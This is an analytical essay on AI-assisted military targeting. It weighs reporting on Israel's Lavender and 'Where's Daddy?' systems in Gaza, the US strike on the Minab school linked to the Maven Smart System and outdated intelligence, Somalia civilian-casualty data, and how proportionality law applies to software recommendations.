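The training data may also have included people who were not fighters. A source who had worked with the data scientists told Abraham that it covered employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whose patterns of communication resemble those of other civilians. The war also changed what the features meant. Moving house and switching phones may be suspicious in peacetime, but people under bombardment often do both.

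A rating does not make anyone a target until an officer chooses a cut-off. The following invented figures are for a town with 500 militants among 10,000 residents:

| Cut-off | People on the list | Militants among them | Civilians among them | Share listed in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| 80 | 250 | 210 | 40 | 16% |
| 70 | 600 | 390 | 210 | 35% |

The software and the town are the same in every row. Lowering the cut-off finds more of the militants, but lengthens the list and normally raises the share of mistakes, because the evidence about the added people is weaker.

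B. said that this happened in practice. On days when there were not enough targets, his unit attacked at a lower threshold, and at times the list filled up with police officers and civil defence staff. He said the system produced 37,000 potential targets "at its peak". Four of Abraham's six sources gave roughly that number, and the military denied that any such kill list existed. On the officers' account, 37,000 is the length of the list at one threshold. It counts the people the software marked, so it doesn't measure how many the army attacked or killed.

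The reported error rate of 10 per cent comes from a check about two weeks into the war, in which intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. The sources said the army then approved sweeping use of the list. With a sample of 300, chance alone would shift the result by only three or four percentage points. A bigger problem is that it is unclear what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham describes the test in one place as measuring accuracy about affiliation with Hamas, and in another about membership of its military wing. Hamas governed Gaza and employed police officers and clerks, so a person affiliated with it could still be a legally protected civilian. If the checkers counted any affiliation as correct, the legally relevant error rate was higher than 10 per cent.

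Nobody has reported that the sample with the 10 per cent error rate came from a list with the same cut-off as the list of 37,000, so we can't conclude that the longer list contained 3,700 mistakes. That number is also doubtful because +972 Magazine gave an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 names were correct, the software had found more than 33,000 militants. Islamic Jihad's fighters would explain part of the difference, but the list would still have had to contain nearly every militant in the territory with few errors. The estimate is rough, so this proves nothing, but it seems more likely that the error rate rose as the list grew, or that "operative" had come to include many people who did not fight.

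The sample also did not cover mistakes later in the targeting process. According to B., the most common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the strike killed whoever was carrying it.

### "Where's Daddy?"

Officers enter names into "Where's Daddy?", often in batches copied from Lavender's list, and the software tracks each person's location, reportedly through their mobile phone. When the person arrives at a particular place, usually the family home, the software alerts a targeting officer, who marks the house for bombing. Abraham's sources said officers entered several thousand names in the first two weeks and tens of thousands later. One source recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

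This system does not assess whether anyone is a militant, so it repeats any mistake in Lavender's list. It also adds an error of its own, since the signal shows the location of a phone rather than a person. Human Rights Watch points out that locations calculated from phone masts are imprecise, and that damage to Gaza's network and power supply made them less precise. Dwoskin found that the army sometimes made a second check. Soldiers obtained live photographs of people in their homes, by a method her source would not describe, and compared them with stored pictures of the men Lavender had flagged. The matches seemed accurate, but a correct match confirmed only that the man in the house was the man on the list, and some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed he was still an active member.

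Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm any other technical details. The military's main statement on its targeting software describes the Gospel and Lavender but does not mention "Where's Daddy?".

### Where the military and the officers disagree

In both accounts, software searches large amounts of data and suggests candidate targets, and people approve the strikes. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observed that the Israeli military did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

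The IDF's accounts conflict on whether its software makes predictions about people. In its reply to the Guardian in April 2024, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied using AI to pick out militants or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". Yet at a conference a year earlier, Colonel Yoav, an IDF commander, had described something very similar to what the IDF later denied. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him on a system, then in operation, that could find "dangerous people" from a list of people already incriminated. He also said that his unit ranked the results and set thresholds.

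Human Rights Watch thinks this system was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. If it was another tool, Lavender might still be a database, but the military's denial covered all the AI systems it used. The military may have meant only that no software makes the final identification, but that is hard to reconcile with the word "predict". On this point, the public record supports the officers' account.

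Both accounts of how targets were checked could be partly true. The military mainly describes its procedures, which require a trained analyst to verify every target, forbid relying on Lavender alone, and require commanders to weigh each strike individually. The officers describe what they and their colleagues did, and people may not have followed the procedures. In December 2024 the New York Times quoted officers who said that some units treated anyone listed in Lavender as a confirmed militant. The IDF (2025) replied that it knew of no such cases, that they would breach its protocols, and that the claim came from three officers out of more than a hundred people the newspaper had interviewed. It added that those officers might not have known about later checks by commanders, which is possible.

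Abraham's sources said that the army itself had authorised officers to adopt the list without examining the underlying intelligence. The two accounts contradict each other on this point, and no order that would settle the matter has become public.

Dwoskin's reporting falls between the two. Her sources said that the army originally required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war, and that some soldiers in the Gaza division attacked without any. Practice may well have differed between units and from month to month. That would explain why Abraham's source B. remembered spending about twenty seconds on a name, while people who spoke to Dwoskin said vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours.

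The military also says that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. That can be true even if the officers' account is correct. An entry in a database becomes a target only when people choose a cut-off and decide that passing it is enough, which the officers complain is what happened.

The military also shifted its emphasis from speed to human control after the press reports appeared. On 2 November 2023 its spokesperson promoted the Gospel as a way "to produce targets at a fast pace". The later statement says that such tools cannot "generate targets on their own". The words "on their own" keep the two statements consistent.

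### Who the sources were

Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets. The November 2023 report drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, some of whom knew mainly about earlier wars. One, who had helped attack targets in previous operations, said only that "to my understanding" the army could now mark the home of any Hamas operative. All the sources were anonymous, and according to Dwoskin it is a crime in Israel to describe military technology without permission.

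An officer in a targeting room would know what appeared on the screen, what checks superiors demanded and roughly how many names were coming through. The officer would be less likely to know how engineers had trained the software, what other units were doing, or whether a commander later cancelled a strike. These witnesses are therefore most reliable on daily practice in their own units and less reliable on error rates and the army as a whole. The claim about civil defence workers in the training data comes from a single source, though a well-placed one.

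Their accounts are not fully consistent. An officer Abraham calls E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said that the army approved automatic use of Lavender's list only after about two weeks, and that the largest batches of names went into the tracking software some weeks after that. However, several described conduct that reflects badly on themselves, and not all were hostile to the technology. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

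Abraham's reporting has less independent confirmation than the amount of coverage suggests. The Guardian published a similar story at the same time, but Fortune (2024) notes that the Guardian had received the accounts from +972. Dwoskin's own reporting, based on more than a dozen interviews and some internal documents, supports Abraham's on the scoring, the factors behind it and the weakened checks. Abraham and Dwoskin both used anonymous sources, so outsiders cannot tell whether their sources overlap.

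Human Rights Watch added technical analysis and some apparently military data that it found in the source code of an army website, but it could not document when, where or how widely the army used any of the tools. Its description of how Lavender learns is partly inferred from Colonel Yoav's talk and Sariel's book. The talk and the book are valuable because senior officers produced them before there were allegations to deny, although they also had an interest in making the technology sound impressive.

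The reporting has changed some expert opinion. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analyst who had at first seen only a limited role for the Gospel wrote that the reports on Lavender challenged many assumptions, but warned that nobody could fully verify them without access to the systems. Legal assessments have the same difficulty. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that finds Lavender in breach of international humanitarian law. Whether that finding is right depends heavily on how the army used the ratings, and the officers and the military disagree about this.

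### Casualty totals and the software's share in them

By December 2024 Gaza's health ministry, which Hamas controls, had counted about 45,000 deaths, more than half of them women and children. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead by May of that year. That was 17 per cent of the roughly 53,000 deaths the ministry had counted by then, and the outlets concluded that the other 83 per cent were civilians. The military said the figures were incorrect. The outlets counted any dead fighter missing from the database as a civilian, so the true civilian share may be lower.

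Even if the figure is exactly right, it does not show how accurate the software was. Suppose ten strikes on family homes each killed the man on the list and five relatives. If the list were perfect, ten of the sixty dead would be fighters and 83 per cent would be civilians. If one of the ten men were a civilian whom the software had marked by mistake, the civilian share would rise only to 85 per cent. Nearly all the civilian deaths in this example come from the decision to bomb the men at home, so even a serious error rate in the list barely changes the civilian share.

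Two weeks into the war, +972 Magazine reported, the dead already included 1,903 children, about 1,000 women and 187 elderly men. According to Abraham's sources, the army began to adopt Lavender's list automatically at roughly that time, so automatic adoption cannot explain those deaths. The software was already in use as an auxiliary tool, however, and may have contributed to them.

Some of the deadliest strikes targeted men Israel knew well. On 17 October 2023 the air force destroyed 16 to 18 houses in Al-Bureij refugee camp, by a resident's count, to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander. Israel did not need a membership score to identify him, though software may have helped to find him.

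Critics and defenders nonetheless make opposite claims about the software's effect on the death toll. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI helped Israel kill more Palestinians than ever before by supplying targets at unprecedented speed and making mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The military told reporters that the Gospel reduced civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

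Each claim depends on what the army would have done without the software. It might have run out of targets and bombed less, as in earlier wars, or it might have kept up the pace with poorer intelligence. The account of the refilled target bank somewhat supports the first possibility, at least for the number of strikes. To estimate the number of deaths, an investigator would need records of individual strikes showing where the recommendation came from, which cut-off applied, what the analyst changed and who died.

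## Whether recommendations track the facts, tested on the Minab school strike

Leaks from a Pentagon inquiry have supplied part of such a record for one American strike. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The case is a real-world change-one-fact test of the factual half of the tracking condition, because the building had stopped being a military site about ten years earlier.

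Much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have wanted to shift blame to another office. They agree fairly well about the outdated record but much less about AI's role.

### From naval base to school

The school building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. The New York Times (2026) found in satellite images that a fence had been put up between the building and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The images also showed that the watchtowers were gone, the building had three public entrances, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the school was still inside the base's outer wall, and its pupils included officers' children and other children from the city.

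In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The note did not reach the official database from which the military develops targets because the tool had no link to it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees it, is years late with an automated replacement.

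Staff had other chances to correct the record. The Decoder reports that they reviewed the building several times after 2019, and Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) discusses a documentary in which a former DIA analyst describes a different problem. He says that internal rules required a fresh review of developed targets every three to five years, but that many records went much longer without one and that the agency's leaders found this acceptable. Both accounts could be true if reviewers renewed old entries without seeking new evidence.

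The military reportedly relied on seven-year-old images. Their age cannot be the whole explanation, because they would date from 2019, when one analyst had already seen that the site was different.

The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office that updated them, told the Associated Press that this work stopped when Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut the office's staff. He said colleagues had long known that the lists were out of date. When the war began, the DIA's data still labelled the school as a military target, and officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used that data to produce the coordinates for the strike.

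### Maven, the approval and the attack

Those officers planned the campaign with the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. The project first worked with Google, which pulled out in 2018 following protests, and then turned to Palantir. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, distinguishes the programme's computer-vision algorithms, which pick out objects such as vehicles in drone and satellite images, from the Smart System, which puts the results on one screen with radar, text reports and other feeds. Users can plan a strike there by clicking and dragging. The software can also suggest and rank targets and help choose munitions and calculate fuel, and it reduces hours or days of planning to minutes, according to Albergotti (2026) in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

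Maven also uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and accounts of what they do differ. Albergotti writes that Claude, made by Anthropic, scans and summarises documents. The New York Times adds that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These descriptions may overlap, since picking a site out of documents could count as finding a point of interest or suggesting a target. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets struck in 96 hours. The Pentagon's sworn declaration supports only the weaker claim that the military used AI in striking 2,000 targets. No public evidence shows that either model handled the Minab record.

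The clearest account of Maven's part in the strike comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, based on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it. Military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and to decisions about the specialists' role.

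Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites sources who say that senior commanders bypassed database notices warning that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. It reports that they did so for "expediency", in a rush to have targets ready for the start of the war. The notices were alerts to re-verify old intelligence, built into the platform staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

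Albergotti's sources say people also normally review planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab, or whether Central Command used "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. One former senior official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

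No public account names the officer who approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he was giving his own assessment.

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and teachers in Minab called parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Many families had not reached the school when the missiles hit, and the dead included parents who had come for their children. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45, but a teacher who survived remembered the first explosion at about 11:16 and a second less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths in war.

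A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Airwars also identified 157 victims by name, 123 of them children, and its highest estimate is 168 deaths. The lowest total from any source is 156, which the Minab prosecutor announced in April after DNA tests. The highest is 182, the sum of the 168 children and 14 adults in one version of the Iranian state media's figures. The prosecutor gave 168 as the earlier count of all the dead, so the often-repeated figure of 168 children is probably a mistake.

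The Pentagon appears to have published no findings as of early December. By Airwars' account, the American military has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base. A general from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress, but Central Command kept it for further review. In June, President Trump said of the missile, "I don't think it was us." Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. By comparison, the Pentagon took responsibility within a month when an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

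### Human error and reliance on AI

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the humans who build target lists. They believed the Minab compound was a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance, and had probably come from a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Analysts failed to recognise changes in the satellite images, find the school in public sources or add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can. A simple internet search might have found the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

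A week earlier, officials had similarly told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Bloomberg's sources later gave a longer list of failures, which Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

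| | Semafor, 18 March 2026 | Bloomberg, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | People involved in the Pentagon's internal review |
| Origin of the error | Analysts missed the school or left it out of the database | Nobody corrected the database |
| Part played by software | AI did not cause the error and might have caught it | Maven recommended the site and some staff trusted it too much |
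| Human checks | Reviewers with old information had little reason for doubt | Planners had little time, and civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site |

The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. In both, people failed to correct a wrong record, but the accounts differ over whether software then made things worse. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on that point because they spoke six months later and had taken part in the inquiry, while Semafor's sources were mostly describing how targeting normally works. But Bloomberg's report does not show that Central Command would have spared the school if its staff had trusted Maven less, since they might have trusted a paper list just as much.

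The claim that AI would have caught the mistake concerns what AI could do, but the military's AI-enabled system at Minab accepted the old label and recommended the school. Computer vision might well have spotted the playground, but according to Albergotti, people request that comparison only after something seems odd. Reviewers whose file described a naval facility would have had no reason to ask, so the check was least likely to happen when the file was wrong and nobody suspected it.

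### Where the pipeline stopped responding

Military experts told Albergotti that officials remove any target they identify as a school. If a clerk had changed the site's entry in the target database from "naval facility" to "school" on 27 February, officials would probably have taken it off the list. As far as outsiders can tell, Maven responded correctly to the data it received.

In Minab, workers put up a fence, the guards left and the building became a school. About ten years later, the pipeline still recommended it as a target and officers still approved it. By this test, even if no algorithm malfunctioned, the pipeline as a whole failed to track the most important fact, that the building was now a school.

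Satellites photographed the new walls, and at least one analyst understood the pictures and wrote a note. The failure occurred between that note and the target database, because no software transferred the information and nobody typed it in. This also raises the separate question of who is responsible when one office knows a fact and another does not.

The repeated reviews, the no-strike list and the final look before the strike could have made up for the gap, but all failed to do so. The alerts about old intelligence did work. The platform could not identify the building as a school, but it did show that its information was too old to rely on. A fuel gauge with a known error can still track the fuel if the crew allows for the error. Central Command's leaders had a similar warning about their data and, if CNN's sources are right, went ahead without allowing for it.

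Tracking does not demand perfection, and a database of hundreds of thousands of sites will always contain mistakes. That would excuse missing a building that had changed hands the week before, but it is a poor excuse for missing a change that had been visible from space for years and that the government's own analyst had reported. Human Rights Watch (2026) pointed out after the strike that the law also required feasible precautions. Checking a recent image of a building on a list prepared well in advance seems feasible.

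Missiles and bombs hit at least five buildings in the compound, according to the Associated Press. The buildings other than the school were presumably still military, so the pipeline classified them correctly. But if their records were as old as the school's, it was correct only by luck, like the viewer of the old Wimbledon final, because it would have recommended those buildings even if their use had changed. Counting correct strikes would therefore make the pipeline look more reliable than it was.

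### Stale data as an old problem

Such failures can happen without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the Central Intelligence Agency used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had checked the site, and the strike killed three people. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were overstretched. In the mid-2010s, some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. Old data, a missed update and planners' trust in another office explain the Belgrade strike, and arguably explain the Minab strike just as well.

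The international law scholars Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but they argue that it carried the fault into decisions at unprecedented speed and scale and left fewer chances to verify the intelligence. In their view, the delays that military planners call friction and tend to regard as waste often give somebody time to doubt a file or telephone a colleague. A shared screen that merges many sources may also hide how old each one is.

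A simple formula separates the two claims:

expected mistaken strikes = N × s × (1 − d)

N is the number of strikes planned from the database, s is the share of records that wrongly show a civilian place as military, and d is the chance that somebody notices the error before the attack. Suppose that one record in a hundred is wrong. With 100 strikes and careful checks that catch 80 per cent of the errors, the formula gives 0.2 mistaken strikes. With 1,000 strikes and hurried checks that catch 20 per cent, it gives 8. In this invented example, the same stale database leads to forty times as many mistaken strikes, because there are ten times as many strikes and the weaker checks miss four times as many of the errors.

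The objection is about s, which neglect can raise even without software, while Woodcock and Dorsey's reply is about N and d. Evidence from the Iran campaign supports their point about N. The United States and Israel hit more sites in the opening days than either had at the start of other recent campaigns, including Gaza, according to an Airwars analysis cited by the Associated Press. People familiar with the inquiry also told Bloomberg that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

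The evidence about d is mixed. Reviewers missed the school several times between 2019 and 2026, when nobody was fighting Iran at this pace, so having more time did not guarantee that anyone would notice. The site was also a fixed building on a prepared list, which leaves far more time for checks than a moving truck does. According to the most specific report about the final days, commanders received warnings and chose to bypass them. If so, they still had a last chance to notice the error and gave it up because they were in a hurry.

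The software may still have contributed to that hurry. A commander who knows that a system can prepare a thousand targets for the first day may plan to strike that many, and then has a reason to ignore alerts that would shorten the list. If the same officers had worked from paper files, they might have struck fewer places and looked at each for longer. This is plausible, but nobody has published the records that could confirm it, such as when the school was added to the first day's list and how long each reviewer had the file open.

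Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. If so, the armed forces sped up the production of targets after they let the checking decline. Woodcock and Dorsey's argument therefore explains well why neglected records became more dangerous in 2026, but less well why this record was wrong or why nobody corrected it in the seven years after an analyst saw the problem.

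AI could also raise d. Some targeting experts want software to compare every entry with public maps and send any mismatch to a person. This check would work even if no reviewer was suspicious, and it might have flagged the Minab school.

### Whether AI has made targeting more accurate

Supporters of military AI go further and say it already protects civilians. A Palantir spokesperson recently called Maven's technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published in November by Airwars and the news site The Intercept, is the most direct public attempt to test such claims. It covers Somalia, where the United States has fought the Islamist group al-Shabab for many years.

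Project Maven's algorithms reached Baledogle, an air base in Somalia, in December 2017, according to a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged American strikes to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, and the table adds the average number of deaths per strike.

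| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose more than threefold, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

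The increase in the rate is the part that bears on accuracy, and it rests on few cases. The rate rose from about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the strikes were independent, a gap at least that large would appear by chance roughly one time in four, even if the real risk had not changed.

The rules for American strikes also changed. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, American forces had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and used private contractors more. The first two changes would probably lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, even without AI. The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty International blamed the looser rules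 for mistakes and misidentification in Somalia, although the American command for Africa rejected Amnesty's findings.

Looser rules could therefore explain the whole result. They could also have hidden a benefit from Maven, if it made some strikes safer while the rules made most of them more dangerous. Or Maven may have contributed to the deaths by finding more people to attack, since one of its purposes was to speed up targeting. An analyst could test these possibilities by splitting the "before" period at March 2017, because about eight months of it already fell under the looser rules. If the rates of strikes and deaths jumped in the spring and then stayed level after December, the rules would be the more likely cause. A second jump in December would suggest that Maven contributed, though it would not prove it.

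The death counts are uncertain too. In early 2020 the Africa command admitted to only two civilian deaths from hundreds of operations over more than a decade, according to The Intercept (2020), although it had internally tracked allegations of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019. Airwars relies mainly on local reports. Its archived 2025 page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths for the campaign since 2007, counting only declared or likely American actions with fairly strong reporting or official confirmation. Shabibi's comparison of two periods totals at least 104 deaths in four years, so it probably includes weaker reports. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, not Airwars, gathered much of the data from before 2019, and a change in how thoroughly people searched for deaths could alter the trend.

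Shabibi's conclusion is more modest than the headline. He considers it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. He also finds no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somalia figures support that finding but do not show that AI increased the harm.

The recognition rates that journalists published in 2024 also concern an early version of the technology. Manson reports that the first Maven models correctly detected less than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. Both sets of figures are little evidence of how well the models in use in late 2026 perform.

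Better recognition would not be enough to prevent mistaken attacks. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, a Syrian village, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the attack was a mistake even though Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, because nobody had established who was inside.

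Albergotti expects military AI to follow self-driving cars, whose occasional terrible accidents can obscure a better average safety record than that of human drivers. Car companies can compare their vehicles' crashes per mile with those of ordinary drivers. A similar comparison for strikes would require knowing which ones used AI, how dangerous each was to begin with and how many civilians died. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when Airwars and The Independent asked about a strike that had killed a civilian, a spokesperson answered that the American military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes. If that is true, the Pentagon cannot make the comparison.

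## Whether recommendations track commanders' proportionality reasoning

At Minab, one correct fact would probably have stopped the attack, because officials take a target off the list once they know it is a school. Proportionality decisions seldom depend on a single fact. The software may have correctly identified a fighter and his address, and bombing him may still be unlawful because too many other people would die. How many is too many depends on what his death would achieve, which somebody has to judge. A pipeline therefore tracks a commander's proportionality reasoning only if a change in that judgement can change the outcome, even when every fact in the file is correct.

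### What a commander has to weigh

The commander weighs the expected civilian harm against a "concrete and direct" military advantage, which excludes vague or distant benefits such as a general loss of enemy morale. This judgment can change from hour to hour. A house that holds a family at midnight may be empty at noon, and a bridge that matters today may be worthless once the enemy's tanks have crossed it.

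In the leading judgment, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the general whose troops had besieged Sarajevo. According to the judges, attackers must first take the required precautions and only then ask whether the remaining harm would be excessive. A strike can therefore break the law even when the harm is not excessive, if the commander could easily have avoided some of it.

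To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the judges asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. Because the test excludes hindsight, a commander who had good grounds to think a building was empty has not broken the proportionality rule if a family turns out to have been inside. Nor is a commander who expected excessive civilian deaths excused if the building turns out to have been empty. Reasonable use also means that a commander cannot ignore warnings in that information. In one shelling that the tribunal examined, half of the victims were soldiers, and the judges still found that the attackers must have expected excessive civilian harm.

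Lawyers usually call this the "reasonable commander" standard, although the judges in Galić wrote "person". The military wording comes from a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor. The committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury, and suggested using those of a reasonable military commander. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) explains the standard as what a trained and competent commander would decide under similar conditions. Reasonable commanders can disagree in close cases, but there are some decisions that none of them could defend.

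The committee had difficulty because civilian deaths and military advantage share no unit of measurement. Deaths can be counted, but the advantage may be preventing a rocket attack, closing a road for a week or depriving a battalion of its best officer. A commander can sometimes convert an advantage into lives saved, but the conversion is usually a guess. People can still compare the two in clear cases. For example, killing a hundred villagers to silence one lookout would clearly be excessive.

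A programmer who wanted to automate the rule would need something like this:

refuse the attack if H > k × A

The proportionality rule can be written as "refuse if H > k × A", where H is the expected civilian harm, A is the anticipated advantage on some scale, and k is the number of civilian deaths that one unit of advantage can justify. The law doesn't specify a scale for A or a value for k. A civilian-casualty limit, L, avoids this problem by leaving out A, so the rule becomes "refuse if H > L". The two rules give the same answers only if k × A equals L for every target in the class, which means every target must offer the same advantage.

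### What a recommendation contains

Officers have said that in Gaza, a recommendation to attack a person contains a name, a score for how likely the person is to be a militant, and a location. An estimate of how many other people are present may come with it or arrive later from another tool.

The score measures confidence in the software's classification, though it is easy to mistake for a measure of military value. A long-retired fighter on whom the army has a lot of data might score 95, while a new commander who is careful with phones scores 70. If staff work from the top of the list, they will attack the people classified with the most confidence, who may not be those with the most military value.

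The score also has to be combined with other uncertainties. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the man is a fighter and a 70 per cent chance that he is still in the building when the bomb lands. The chance of killing a fighter is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent, so the commander should value the attack at less than two-thirds of what the man's certain death would be worth. The expected harm to the neighbours does not shrink in the same way, because they are there whether he is or not. A commander who sees only "90" on the screen will overrate the attack. (If the doubt about who he is becomes serious, the rule of distinction forbids the strike before proportionality comes up.)

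According to *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, a commander needs a fair evaluation of the evidence to make a reasonable decision, including the quality of the sources, the remaining uncertainties and other possible explanations. A single number hides most of this information. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024) adds that commanders already struggled to supervise ordinary intelligence work and are even less able to challenge statistical correlations they only partly understand.

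Even a fully accurate score and headcount would leave out what the target's death would achieve this week, whether the army could capture him or strike him somewhere else, and what it would lose by waiting until tomorrow. A commander might know these things from other reports, or ask about them, but nothing in the reported output would prompt the question.

Software may also settle some of these questions without anyone treating them as moral choices. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, mentions an Israeli system called Fire Factory, which reportedly takes approved targets, calculates munition loads, assigns the targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. The timing of a strike can affect how many people it kills. If a scheduling program picks the time based on which aircraft are available, and nobody updates the estimate of civilian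 harm, a logistical decision has changed the harm that should be weighed against military advantage.

### The limits reported in Gaza

In April 2024 two of Abraham's sources said that, in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 civilians, by one account, or 20, by the other, for each junior operative that Lavender had marked. They said the army had previously accepted no civilian deaths when it attacked low-ranking militants. They also said it had on several occasions authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians for a battalion or brigade commander. One source put the authorised number at about 300 for Ayman Nofal, the brigade commander killed at Al-Bureij.

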